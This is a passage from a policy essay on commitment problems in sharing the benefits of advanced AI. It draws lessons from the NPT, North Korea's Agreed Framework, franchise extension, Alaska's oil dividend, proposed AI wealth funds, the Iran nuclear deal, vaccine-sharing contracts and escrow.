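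Nuclear energy offers the longest record of exchanging technology for restraint. After Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech in 1953, the United States trained foreign scientists, published much of its research on reactors and supplied dozens of countries with research reactors or fuel. Recipients promised to use this help peacefully, but they did not have to renounce nuclear weapons.

Such a promise achieved little in India's case. Canada agreed in 1956 to supply India with a research reactor, and the United States provided heavy water to run it. India promised to use both only for peaceful purposes, with no international inspections to verify this. In 1974, it used plutonium from the reactor in its first nuclear test, which it described as a peaceful explosion. Canada then ended its nuclear cooperation, but India already had the material and expertise it needed.

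The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, required much more in return. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections. By the end of 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to ban transfers of nuclear weapons, but other states objected that they would be giving up nuclear weapons for nothing. The final treaty therefore committed all members to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge for peaceful uses.

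Stafford and Trager see the Goldilocks effect in these negotiations. Several countries were close enough to a bomb that the superpowers had to offer them something, while most others were far enough away that they valued civil nuclear help more than a weapons programme. The historian Dane Swango, whom they cite, disputes that the treaty was this kind of bargain, because the United States was not committed to helping every state that renounced nuclear weapons and also helped some that stayed outside the treaty. But he agrees that states without nuclear weapons demanded something in return for joining.

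About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them, far fewer than President Kennedy feared in 1963. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is part of the reason, but American protection also gave countries such as Germany and Japan less need for a bomb, and some of the treaty's members never wanted one.

Research suggests that civil nuclear help can both encourage and discourage the spread of weapons. Stafford and Trager cite studies by Matthew Fuhrmann, Matthew Kroenig, and Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow which found that states that received nuclear assistance were more likely to pursue or acquire weapons. This may be partly because states that already wanted a bomb sought more help, although the Indian case shows that the help itself can matter. But Fuhrmann also found that states in the NPT were less likely to start a weapons programme, and Rebecca Davis Gibbons found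 that the prospect of civil help persuaded some states to join the treaty, especially after the Indian test, when most major suppliers began to demand non-proliferation commitments first. According to *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology*, there is still "a robust debate" about whether the whole system has done more harm than good.

These findings suggest that the conditions attached to help matter a lot. Atoms for Peace often gave recipients a better chance of building a bomb without requiring them to renounce nuclear weapons. NPT members could still acquire much of the same knowledge, but they risked losing fuel, equipment and trade if inspectors caught them misusing it.

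The NPT also leaves its members able to retaliate, since any member can withdraw with three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. This gives suppliers a reason to keep helping countries such as Japan, which could probably build a bomb fairly quickly. The option to withdraw has done much less to enforce the nuclear states' vague promise to work towards disarmament. Members would have to threaten a joint withdrawal to put real pressure on the nuclear states, and most would lose more than they gained by leaving.

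The treaty's term was another source of pressure. It originally provided for a conference after 25 years to decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for fixed periods. The deal did not collapse as the date approached, probably because most members still valued it and expected it to continue. In 1995 the members extended it indefinitely. In exchange, those without nuclear weapons won new disarmament pledges, but they gave up the chance to demand more at the next expiry.

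### The Agreed Framework with North Korea

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, but inspectors found in 1992 that it had probably made more plutonium than it admitted. In 1993 it announced that it would leave the treaty, then suspended its withdrawal a day before it took effect. The next year it unloaded about 8,000 spent fuel rods from its reactor at Yongbyon. The rods held enough plutonium for around five bombs, and the United States considered bombing the site. Former president Jimmy Carter's visit to Pyongyang reopened negotiations, and the two governments signed the Agreed Framework in October 1994.

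The agreement divided the exchange into stages. North Korea would stop making plutonium at once but keep its facilities until the United States and its partners had built two modern reactors, whose plutonium is harder to use for weapons.

| Planned stage | North Korea's part | The American side's part | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| First months | Freeze the reactor, the plutonium plant and work on two larger reactors | Start oil deliveries and ease trade restrictions | The freeze began quickly, but the United States kept most sanctions until 2000 |
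| During construction | Keep the freeze and store the fuel rods under inspection | Deliver 500,000 tons of oil a year and build the new reactors | The freeze held until late 2002, while oil often came late and construction fell years behind |
| Before key nuclear parts arrive | Let inspectors establish how much plutonium it had made | Complete a large part of the project | The parties never got this far |
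| As the first new reactor nears completion | Send the fuel rods abroad, then start dismantling the old facilities | Deliver the nuclear parts and finish the reactor | The parties never got this far |
| By completion of the second | Finish dismantling | Finish the second reactor | The parties never got this far |

South Korea and Japan agreed to pay for most of the construction through a consortium with the United States. The target date was 2003, but workers did not pour the first concrete for the reactor buildings until August 2002. Money for oil was also hard to secure, because Republicans won control of Congress a few weeks after the signing and many of them disliked the deal.

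Meanwhile, North Korea had secretly acquired technology from Pakistan for enriching uranium, another way to make a bomb. In October 2002 American officials confronted North Korea with intelligence about this. They said North Korean officials had admitted it, which North Korea later denied. The consortium then stopped the oil shipments. In December North Korea removed the seals from its facilities and expelled the inspectors, and in January 2003 it announced its withdrawal from the NPT. It extracted the plutonium from the stored rods and tested its first nuclear device in October 2006.

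The staging protected North Korea well. When the oil stopped, the country still had the reactor, the rods and the engineers, and it could retaliate within weeks. If it had shipped the rods abroad in 1995, it would have had much less to retaliate with. The staging gave the United States little protection, because most of the plutonium programme was still ready to restart after eight years of restraint.

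But the freeze stopped work on the two larger reactors, which could have produced enough plutonium for dozens of bombs a year, and North Korea never finished them. The United States spent about $400 million on oil, far less than a war would have cost.

The United States ended the oil deliveries even though North Korea could retaliate. In the repeated game, the discovery of the enrichment programme lowered *R*, the American payoff from keeping the deal, because the freeze no longer blocked every route to a bomb. Some Bush administration officials had also thought the deal was bad from the start. North Korea may have always wanted a second route to a bomb, or it may have started to hedge when the promised reactors and better relations did not appear. Its secret work resembles the hidden research in Stafford and Trager's model, because North Korea kept receiving oil while it prepared to leave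 the deal.

### Paying states that start programmes

Critics of the Agreed Framework complained that it rewarded North Korea for breaking its promises. Other states might then start dangerous programmes in order to be rewarded for giving them up. Justen raises the same worry about AI, and the Goldilocks effect gives it some support. In Stafford and Trager's example, a laggard that is three discoveries behind gets no offer, while one that is two behind gets a steady supply of knowledge. A laggard that is three behind therefore has a reason to make one more discovery before it negotiates.

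The incentive is weaker if a programme costs more than it is likely to earn. Suppose a nuclear programme costs $5 billion and has a 50% chance of leading to a deal worth $8 billion. The expected payment is $4 billion, so a state that only wanted money would not start. A state that also valued having the bomb at $3 billion would start, because an even chance of getting the payment or keeping the bomb is worth $5.5 billion on average. The bomb alone would not have justified the cost. Payments are therefore most likely to tempt states that were already interested. Few states, if any, seem to have started a nuclear programme mainly to be bought off. Most feared a rival or wanted prestige, and many faced sanctions or the threat of attack while pursuing the bomb.

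The objection is stronger for AI because an AI laboratory can earn money while it builds up bargaining power. A government that subsidised a laboratory in the hope of a deal might lose little if nobody offered it one. It would also be hard to prove that the government had wanted anything other than economic growth.

One solution is to set a cutoff date in the past. The NPT recognises as nuclear states only those that had tested a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, so India could not gain that status by testing in 1974. An AI agreement could similarly base payments on the compute that each country had before negotiations began. This would remove the reward for building more, but the baseline would become outdated as countries changed. A country that developed a frontier laboratory after the cutoff might refuse to stop its work for a payment based on the little compute it had before.

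Another solution is to give benefits to every state that complies, including those that never had a programme. The NPT offers all its members help with civil nuclear technology partly for this reason. If Brazil and Ghana received the same access to models for staying below a limit on training runs, Brazil would gain nothing by exceeding the limit first. This costs the provider more, and giving every country a payment large enough to satisfy China would be enormously expensive. A provider could offer everyone the same basic benefits and negotiate extra ones with the few countries that already have frontier programmes, but those extra benefits would still give other countries some reason to build their own.

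## Promises to a country's own public

A government that could break a promise to a rival could also break one to its own citizens. Suppose the United States promised every American a yearly payment from the profits of AI. If the payments stopped, citizens could vote, sue, strike or, as a last resort, revolt. Unlike China, they could not retaliate by restarting a frontier AI laboratory. AI may also weaken some of the responses they do have, while making the promised payments more valuable.

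### Why elites shared the vote

During the nineteenth century, the rich in most Western countries let poorer people vote, although this was likely to raise their own taxes. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that the rich did so to prevent revolution. Paying the poor would have been cheaper, but the poor had little reason to believe the payments would continue, because the rich could stop them once the threat of revolt passed if they still held power. Revolts are hard to organise, so the threat is serious only in some years, such as after a lost war.

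For example, suppose a poor citizen earns 50 a year, and the highest workable tax on the rich would add 30. A revolution would destroy much of the country's wealth but still leave each poor citizen with 65 a year. If people value next year's income at 90% of this year's, the choices in a year of unrest have these values:

| What the poor citizen gets | Value |
|---|---|
| No transfers | 500 |
| A transfer this year only | 530 |
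| Revolution | 650 |
| A transfer every year | 800 |

The poor would accept a yearly transfer instead of revolting if they believed the elite would keep paying it. But the elite will pay only in years when revolution threatens. If that happens in a fraction *q* of years, the promise is worth 530 + 270*q* to the poor, so it prevents a revolution only if *q* is at least 44%. If threats are rarer, the elite must give the poor the vote to prevent one, because a poor majority can then set taxes even in years without a threat.

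A well-organised public may therefore be less likely to win the vote, because it threatens the elite often enough to keep receiving payments. Acemoglu and Robinson think this helps explain why Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party, built a welfare state in the nineteenth century while Britain and France gave more people the vote. *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) notes that they later corrected the model's main formal result, but the arithmetic above does not depend on that result.

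The model also assumes that nobody can take the vote away. In 1850, soon after France introduced universal male suffrage, its legislators took the vote from 2.8 million men. A vote is harder to cancel than a payment, but both need protection.

### Evidence from Britain

Britain extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884, each time after unrest. Taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to 19% in 1927, although the First World War must account for some of that. Income inequality fell sharply between 1871 and 1901.

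Acemoglu and Robinson also quote Earl Grey, the prime minister in 1832, as wanting reform "to prevent the necessity for revolution". But Osborne (2024), in *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"*, shows that their quotation joins statements from two occasions. He argues that by "revolution" Grey meant a drastic change to the electoral system, not an uprising.

Election results provide better evidence. In the winter of 1830–31, farm labourers rioted across much of the English countryside. In *Democratization under the threat of revolution*, Aidt and Franck counted the riots within ten kilometres of each of the 244 English constituencies. Constituencies with more riots nearby swung towards pro-reform candidates in the 1831 election, and by the most cautious estimate the riots explain about half of those candidates' gains. The labourers could not vote, so the change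 came from voters and landowners who had seen the violence.

Members of Parliament seem to have responded more to peaceful pressure. In March 1831, the reform bill passed a crucial stage by 302 votes to 301. *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?* (Aidt and Franck) finds that petitions and public meetings influenced this vote more than violence did, and that only urban riots, not rural ones, had any effect. Some members also supported the bill because their own areas would gain seats.

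In *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?*, Lizzeri and Persico (2004) offer the main rival explanation, that the elite gains from a larger electorate even if nobody threatens the elite. A politician with £1,000 to spend can give £20 each to 50 voters, but only four shillings each to 5,000. With more voters, he does better by promising something that benefits everyone, such as clean water. Wealthy people who received no favours under the old system might therefore vote to enlarge the electorate. British cities badly needed such spending because cholera spread from poor districts to rich ones.

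The spending figures partly support this account. Local government's share of public spending rose from 17% in 1790 to 41% in 1890, and much of the local spending went to sewers, water and roads. Welfare spending fell from 2% of GDP in 1820 to below 1% for most of the century. But the 1832 reform mainly gave the vote to property owners, who had little reason to raise welfare payments. Lizzeri and Persico accept that fear of revolution may have mattered too.

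Other explanations account less well for why the poor got the vote. Changing values probably did more than fear to win British women the vote, but they don't explain why Sweden and Germany extended the vote so much later than Britain. Party rivalry shaped Britain's 1867 reform, yet the Conservatives who passed it lost the next election.

If Acemoglu and Robinson are right, the public got a lasting share because it was dangerous to the elite. Lizzeri and Persico's account, if correct, means that common interests with the elite can be enough to secure one, and those interests need not depend on anyone's labour. Rich people would still want clean water in an automated economy, though they might not want to pay everyone an income.

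### When a state needs its people less

Governments and companies now depend on ordinary people. In the United States, taxes on wages provide most federal revenue. Companies need workers and customers, and armies need soldiers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd. Drago and Laine's *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) describes what might happen if AI replaced most of this labour. It compares AI with oil in countries whose rulers live on oil revenue and neglect their citizens. If AI produced the income, neither governments nor companies would earn a return on educating people, and both might stop investing in them. Drago says on the Limitless Podcast that this is an incentive to neglect people, not a guarantee that it will happen.

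*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that the public could lose influence without a coup or a hostile AI. Each company and ministry might replace people with AI to save money. As the state came to rely less on workers' taxes and cooperation, it would have less reason to respond to their wishes. Companies that earned more from AI could also spend more on lobbying for rules that favoured further automation, so the public's losses of economic and political influence would reinforce each other.

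AI could weaken or strengthen the threat of revolt. In the earlier example, suppose automated police and surveillance reduced what a revolution would bring people from 65 a year to 45. People who earned 50 would no longer revolt, and the elite could stop all transfers. But if AI also caused mass unemployment and cut their earnings to 20, revolution would be attractive again, even with the better policing.

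One reply is that people have rights that do not depend on their usefulness as workers. Most retired Americans do no paid work, yet Social Security pays out more than $1.5 trillion a year, and politicians rarely try to cut it because retired people vote. Norway was already a democracy with strong courts when it found oil, and it used the money to build a fund for the whole country. Property also protects people who don't work, since a shareholder receives dividends whether or not anyone needs her labour.

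This reply is strongest for the near future, when countries start with working elections and courts, and weaker over several decades. Today's workers support pensions partly because they expect to retire themselves, and their taxes fund those pensions. Court rulings also depend on officials and police to carry them out. In Germany in 1918, army units revolted and the old rulers had to accept democracy. A government with automated forces would not face such a revolt, so it could ignore a court or cancel an election at less risk. Existing rights may therefore last a long time but be hard to recover once lost.

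### Alaska's oil dividend

Alaska has paid its residents a yearly share of its resource wealth since 1982, which makes it the best available test of an AI dividend. Oil companies pay the state royalties for oil from public land. In 1976, voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of this income into the Alaska Permanent Fund, whose principal the state must invest and cannot spend. The amendment let the legislature decide how to use the investment earnings and did not create a dividend.

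Alaska's legislature created the Permanent Fund dividend by ordinary law. Its first plan paid long-term residents more, but the US Supreme Court struck this down, and in 1982 each eligible resident received $1,000. After that, the amount followed a formula that takes 21% of the fund's total income over the last five years and gives half of that to residents. If the fund earned $5 billion in each of five years, the dividend would be about $2.6 billion, or $4,100 each for 640,000 people.

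For more than three decades, Alaska paid the dividend that the formula required. Then oil prices collapsed in 2014, and the state soon had a deficit of more than $3 billion. It had no income tax, and legislators could not agree to introduce one. In 2016, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for that year's dividend.

State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators sued, arguing that the law required the state to pay the full amount automatically. The Alaska Supreme Court ruled against them in August 2017. Alaska's constitution generally forbids reserving state income for one purpose, and the court found that the 1976 amendment made an exception for deposits into the fund but not for dividends. The legislature must therefore approve the dividend each year, and the governor can veto it. The formula is still law, but the state has not paid the full amount since.

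| Year | Dividend per person | What determined it |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $2,072 | The formula |
| 2016 | $1,022 | The governor's veto |
| 2022 | $3,284 | The yearly budget, after oil prices rose; includes $662 of energy relief |
| 2025 | $1,000 | The yearly budget; the formula would have given roughly $3,800 |

After inflation, the 2025 dividend was worth less than a third of the first one. A 2018 law limits the state's annual withdrawals from the fund to about 5% of its average value, but does not divide the money between dividends and public services. Dividends therefore compete with school funding for the money every spring.

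Voters reacted in 2018, when Walker abandoned his campaign for re-election and Mike Dunleavy won after promising full dividends and repayment of the earlier cuts. The legislature refused to fund either promise in full. Many Alaskans wanted a large dividend, good schools and no income tax, and they could not get all three through elections.

Alaska's record partly supports both sides of the argument about AI. The state got most of its income from oil for decades, yet it has paid every resident a dividend every year, probably because no politician could safely abolish it. But the government halved the payment as soon as it wanted the money, and the courts could not restore it. The constitution protects the fund's savings well but does almost nothing to protect residents' income from them. An AI fund with the same rules could become enormous while paying citizens very little.

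### Public stakes in AI companies

The most detailed American proposal is the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in June 2026. Companies with at least $200 million in annual AI revenue would pay a one-time tax by giving half their shares to a public fund. TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants* puts the fund's value at $7 trillion. The fund would pay out 5% of its value each year, or $350 billion, which is just over $1,000 per American. The payment would rise and fall in proportion to AI share prices.

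The government would also gain control over the companies. It would hold voting shares and as many board seats as the other owners, according to PYMNTS's *Bernie Sanders Prepping Bill To Give the Public 50% Stakes in AI*, which described the plan before its introduction. The president would nominate a seven-member commission to run the fund, subject to Senate approval. Attack of the Fanboy's *Bernie Sanders wants every American to get a $1,000 check* reports that the commission could block company decisions it judged harmful to the public.

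TAG24 gives the bill virtually no chance of passing. Even if Congress passed it, companies or shareholders could challenge the forced transfer as unconstitutional, according to a Congressional Research Service study described in IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026). Challengers could argue, for example, that the government was taking property without compensation.

If the fund survived in court, a later Congress could still repeal the dividend or spend the money on something else. In 1960, the Supreme Court ruled that people who had paid Social Security taxes had no property right to their future benefits, so Congress could change them. Citizens would probably have no stronger legal claim to a dividend that Congress created by ordinary law.

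A large public stake could also make the government less dependent on citizens. The fund's $350 billion a year would equal about 7% of present federal revenue. If the shares became ten times more valuable, the fund would yield about two-thirds of present revenue, and a government that kept this money could rely far less on taxpayers. This resembles the oil-state problem that Drago and Laine fear. Senator Angus King's more immediate concern is that a government that owned part of a company would have a conflict of interest when it considered rules that might reduce the company's profits (Chalfant 2026, in *Debatable*). Norway's fund, which Sanders cites as a model, limits its holdings to 10% of any company.

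President Trump has also considered public stakes, after OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman pitched the idea to him. According to TAG24, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favours a sovereign wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Bessent wants to put the shares into "Trump accounts". Congress created these investment accounts for children in 2025, and the money generally can't be withdrawn until the child turns 18. Senator Elizabeth Warren has proposed a levy on AI companies to support workers who lose their jobs to AI. Unlike the Windfall Clause, these plans are for Americans only.

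| Proposal | Who could cancel it? | What could citizens do? |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders's fund and dividend | Courts could strike down the share transfer; Congress could repeal the dividend | Vote, since they would probably have no right to future payments |
| Lutnick's wealth fund | Depends on the law that created it; without a required dividend, the government could simply keep the income | Vote |
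| AI shares in children's accounts | Congress could stop new deposits or tax the gains heavily | Sue if the government took shares they already owned; otherwise vote |
| Warren's levy | Congress could repeal it or cut the support | Vote; workers might be able to appeal over support already due |

Shares in a citizen's own account are the safest of these benefits, because the government would normally have to pay compensation to take them. Unlike Alaska's dividend, they also don't depend on a yearly budget. But children's accounts would leave out most adults, and a promise to add shares later would be no safer than a promised dividend. Congress would have to transfer the shares before they became valuable enough to tempt a later government to keep them.

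Individual owners can also lose their shares by selling them. In the early 1990s, the Russian government gave citizens vouchers that they could exchange for shares in state companies. Many people who needed cash sold theirs cheaply, and a small group of investors gained control of valuable businesses. A ban on sales until retirement would reduce this risk, but someone who lost her job to AI might need the money much sooner. An account that paid dividends while the shares stayed locked would give her some income, but only if the companies paid dividends, and OpenAI and Anthropic were still making losses when Sanders introduced his bill.

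A federal constitutional amendment could protect the payments themselves, which Alaska's amendment does not do. It would be very hard to pass and equally hard to repeal, because either step would need two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. Courts could then order the government to pay, but only a government that still obeyed courts would comply. For this reason, Drago and Laine doubt that institutions alone would be stable. They also want developers to spread technology that keeps people economically useful, so that the public has something to withhold if a government breaks its promise.

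## Treaties, contracts and deposits that make a broken promise costly

A constitutional amendment makes a promise to citizens more believable because it is hard to repeal, but no constitution binds states to keep their promises to each other. A provider that wants foreign governments to rely on its promise can instead arrange to face a penalty if it breaks its word, such as a damaged reputation, a lost court case or a forfeited deposit.

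### Four kinds of cost

A state can make a promise or threat more believable by accepting a cost. Political scientists call this a costly signal. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) sorts these costs into four kinds, based on when the state bears them and whether they depend on what it does later. The table applies the four kinds to an American promise to share AI profits with Brazil.

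| Kind of cost | When does the United States pay? | Does it matter whether it keeps the promise? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | Now | No | Spend $5 billion setting up an agency to distribute the money |
| Instalment cost | Later | No | Commit to running the agency for 20 years |
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks the promise | Sign a treaty with a $5 billion fine |
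| Reducible cost | Now | Yes, it gets the money back if it keeps the promise | Deposit $5 billion with a foreign bank |

Quek focused mainly on threats. In his example of a reducible cost, a government builds bomb shelters before a war and recovers part of the expense if it fights, because the shelters reduce the harm it suffers. Patell and Guest adapt the idea to promises of restraint, so that a state recovers its costs by keeping its promise.

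Real signals often combine several kinds of cost. If the United States builds a nuclear base in an allied country, construction is a sunk cost and upkeep, which Quek puts at about $260 million a year, is an instalment cost. Promises to pay in instalments can also be hard to trust. A government that commits to running an agency for 20 years could close it after two, so it may need a treaty or contract to make the commitment believable.

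To test the four kinds, Quek asked 1,707 American adults about an imaginary country that threatened war over a piece of territory. Different groups read that the threat's cost was 0, 2 or 10, where 10 meant extremely costly. For sunk costs, instalments and tied hands, the threat was more believable than a free one at a cost of 10, but not at 2. Reducible costs made it more believable even at 2. This is mildly encouraging for deposits, though the experiment tested threats rather than promises, and the country got its whole payment back if it carried out the threat.

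### Why a cheating state would pay too

Sunk and instalment costs have a serious weakness when the promiser expects to become very powerful. Suppose China will attack American AI projects unless the United States reassures it, and the United States would lose 10 from an attack. An honest US government would never use a decisive advantage against China, but an aggressive one would, and would gain 100 from it.

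| | Honest government | Aggressive government |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff if it reassures China at a sunk cost of 5 | −5 | 95 |
| Payoff if it does nothing and China attacks | −10 | −10 |
| Most it would pay to reassure China | 10 | 110 |

An aggressive US government would pay more than an honest one to be left alone, because it has more to gain. Any nonrefundable payment large enough to deter the aggressive government would also deter the honest one, so China can't tell from the payment which kind it is dealing with. The same is true of instalments, which the United States owes whether or not it keeps its promise.

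With a large enough penalty for breaking the promise, China does not need to know which kind of government it faces. If the United States would lose more than 100 by using its advantage against China, even the aggressive government would hold back. The penalty helps China identify an aggressive government only in the unusual case where that government would rather fight now than leave its advantage unused. It would then refuse a penalty above 110, and the refusal would show China that it is aggressive.

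Observers may still respond to sunk costs. *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, by Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, reports a survey experiment in which both sunk costs and tied hands affected how members of Israel's parliament judged a state's resolve. If governments react similarly to AI promises, an expensive gesture could reassure a rival even though a government planning to cheat would have made it too.

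The easiest way for a government to commit itself is to make its promise in public, so that it would lose votes or allies by breaking it. Patell and Guest doubt that these losses would be large enough. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to China if the voters benefit, and a country with a huge lead needs other countries' goodwill less. Concern for reputation should be more effective at securing smaller promises, such as one to give allies early access to new models, while the United States still needs those allies for chips and bases.

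### From a pledge to a contract

The obstacles a government or company faces in breaking a promise depend on the promise's legal form. American law matters most because the United States would be the provider in most proposals.

| Form | Who must agree to it? | Who can end it? | What can the recipient do if the provider breaks it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public pledge | The president, or a company's board | The same person or board, or a successor | Complain |
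| Executive agreement | The president | A later president, usually after giving notice | Make a claim under international law |
| Ratified treaty | The president and two-thirds of the Senate | In practice a later president, usually after giving notice | Make a claim under international law, and sometimes go to an American court |
| Contract | The company, or an agency with authority to spend | Neither side alone without owing compensation | Sue or go to arbitration |

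A pledge is the easiest commitment to change. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, Semafor reported. Under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic may have had good reason to fear that pausing while others continued would help less careful developers, but it needed no one else's consent to make the change and owed no one compensation.

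A ratified treaty is harder to make than an executive agreement but not much harder to leave. The Congressional Research Service's *Withdrawal from International Agreements* notes that the Constitution does not set out how to end a treaty. President Carter ended a defence treaty with Taiwan without asking the Senate, and when members of Congress sued, the Supreme Court dismissed the case without deciding whether he had the power to do so. In 2002 President George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty after giving six months' notice. Congress can also override a treaty within the United States by passing a later law.

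Congress could make it harder for a president to withdraw from an AI treaty. In 2023 it barred presidents from leaving NATO without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or a new act of Congress. No court has tested whether such a law binds the president.

Contracts can survive a change in the law better than treaties do. In the 1980s, federal regulators promised some American savings banks favourable accounting treatment if they took over failing ones. Congress abolished that treatment in 1989, and in 1996 the Supreme Court held the government liable for breaking its contracts. The banks could claim money but couldn't get the old rules back. A foreign government with a contract for access to frontier models might likewise win compensation but still not get access.

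Contracts are harder to write for things that don't exist yet. Forethought points out that courts in most common-law countries generally won't let people sign away income from a contract that nobody has made yet. For example, an American probably couldn't sell her share of a future national AI dividend before the government had created one. This is less of a problem for the Windfall Clause, because a company would owe part of its profits only after earning them.

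### The Iran nuclear deal

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), had a very weak legal form but an unusually strong penalty. Iran agreed to give up most of its enriched uranium, remove about two-thirds of its centrifuges and accept close inspection. In return, the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China would lift sanctions.

Nobody signed the Iran nuclear deal, which described the parties' commitments as "voluntary measures". Most of the sanctions ended on 16 January 2016, according to USIP's *Legality of Withdrawing from Nuclear Deal*. By then Iran had shipped most of its enriched uranium to Russia and filled the core of a reactor with concrete.

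The penalty was the return of UN sanctions through a procedure called "snapback". Normally, the UN Security Council needs nine of its fifteen votes to impose sanctions, and any of the five permanent members can veto them, so Russia or China could have protected Iran if it cheated. Under snapback, a participant that accused Iran of serious violations first had to take the dispute to a joint commission, which had up to 35 days to resolve it (Security Council Report, 2025). The accuser could then notify the Security Council, and the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so France, for example, could bring the sanctions back even if every other member objected.

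Iran had no similar way to punish the United States for breaking the deal. It could complain to the same commission, but snapback would only have restored sanctions on Iran, so its real remedy was to restart its nuclear programme.

President Trump left the deal in May 2018, although inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping its main commitments. According to the Congressional Research Service, American law did not stop a president from leaving because the Obama administration had treated the deal as a non-binding political commitment. The renewed American sanctions cut Iran's oil exports by well over half. European governments wanted to keep trading, but European companies left Iran because they feared losing access to American banks and customers. The other providers couldn't deliver the promised benefits without the United States.

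*Elements of Its Own Demise* (2019) argues that the Iran nuclear deal's weak legal form contributed to Trump's withdrawal, because President Obama neither submitted the deal to the Senate as a treaty nor used the formalities of an ordinary executive agreement. The criticism is partly right, since a deal with support from both parties would have been more embarrassing to abandon. But a treaty would have needed 67 votes in the Senate, and in September 2015, 58 of the 100 senators voted to advance a resolution against the deal. Obama's realistic choice was between a legally weak deal and no deal, and Trump could probably have withdrawn from a treaty too.

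Iran kept to the limits for another year, then began to exceed them in steps. In August 2020 the United States tried to trigger snapback. In a letter published by the UN Security Council (2020), it argued that the resolution still named it as a participant even though it had stopped giving Iran relief. Thirteen Council members rejected this, according to a statement quoted in Iran International's *E3 says Iran left no choice but to reimpose UN sanctions*, and the UN did not restore the sanctions. An AI agreement with a similar penalty should therefore specify whether a party that leaves can still trigger it.

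Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran in August 2025. Their power to do so was due to expire on 18 October, and they had failed to reach a deal with Iran to extend it in exchange for more openness about Iran's nuclear programme (Davenport, 2025, *European Countries Move to Restore UN Sanctions on Iran*). On 19 September, only Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted to keep the sanctions lifted (Arms Control Association, *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*). The sanctions returned eight days later.

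The snapback procedure worked as its designers intended, but it was much less successful as a deterrent. By September 2025 Iran held 48 times as much enriched uranium as the deal allowed, the European ministers said, according to bne IntelliNews' *EU and UK reimpose nuclear sanctions on Iran following snapback mechanism activation*. American sanctions had already done most of the economic damage that snapback threatened, so Iran had less to lose. The Europeans also waited six years after Iran first exceeded the limits, probably because using the penalty would destroy what remained of the deal. Smaller penalties for smaller violations might have been easier to use. China and Russia could not stop the sanctions from returning, but they denied that the Europeans had the right to restore them, which makes full enforcement unlikely.

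### Vaccines promised in advance

A pandemic or a sudden advance in AI can make a promised good far more valuable just when the provider has to hand it over. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) gives agreements to share medical supplies as an example of a commitment problem, because governments come under great pressure to break them in a crisis.

COVAX, which the World Health Organization and its partners set up in 2020 to buy COVID-19 vaccines for countries at every income level, aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021. Rich countries had already reserved much of the early supply, and COVAX relied heavily on one manufacturer, the Serum Institute of India. When infections surged in India in spring 2021, the Indian government stopped almost all vaccine exports for months. In September COVAX cut its forecast to about 1.4 billion doses, and it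 did not reach its first billion until January 2022. Rich countries donated doses, but many arrived too close to their expiry date for poorer countries to use.

The WHO had prepared better for influenza. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing samples of a dangerous bird flu virus because companies used such samples to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. The WHO's members responded in 2011 with the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, which requires vaccine manufacturers to sign a contract before they receive virus samples from the WHO's network. Each manufacturer chooses from a list of commitments, which include donating at least 10% of its pandemic vaccine to the WHO as it produces the doses and reserving another 10% at affordable prices.

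This contract has two advantages over COVAX's orders. The company signs while it needs the samples and before anyone knows which company will have a valuable vaccine. The WHO receives a share of each batch instead of waiting behind richer customers. If a company that chose the 10% donation makes 50 million doses in its first month, it owes the WHO 5 million of them that month.

No influenza pandemic has tested the contracts, and they don't bind governments, which can still block exports from factories in their countries. Such a block stopped COVAX's supplies even though it also had contracts. During the 2009 influenza pandemic, Australia made the manufacturer CSL supply Australians before it exported vaccine to the United States. An AI developer could similarly reserve 10% of its computing capacity for poorer countries as each data centre opened, but the US government could still forbid it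 to serve them, as it did with Fable 5. Contracts with developers in several countries would reduce this risk.

### Money in escrow

In escrow, a third party holds an asset and uses agreed rules to decide who gets it. States have used escrow when neither trusted the other enough to go first. In January 1981 the United States moved about $8 billion of frozen Iranian money to an account at the Bank of England that Algeria's central bank controlled. Algeria released the money after 52 American hostages had left Iran, although most of it went to repay or secure Iran's debts to banks. Escrow was fairly easy in this case because the money already existed and the exchange took less than a day.

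The same settlement included a long-term deposit that worked less smoothly. Iran put $1 billion in an account to pay American claims against it and promised to refill the account whenever it fell below $500 million. In the 1990s Iran let the balance stay below that level for years, which shows that a promise to add money later needs its own guarantee.

Patell and Guest identify three difficulties in using escrow to secure American promises about AI. The first is when to return the deposit. Suppose the United States promises Brazil $10 billion a year for ten years and deposits $100 billion. If it gets the whole deposit back after five years, it can then stop paying without forfeiting anything and save $50 billion. If it gets back $10 billion after each payment, the deposit always equals what it still owes. Escrow is safer for the United States than paying everything in advance, because it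 can recover the rest of the deposit if Brazil breaks its side of the deal.

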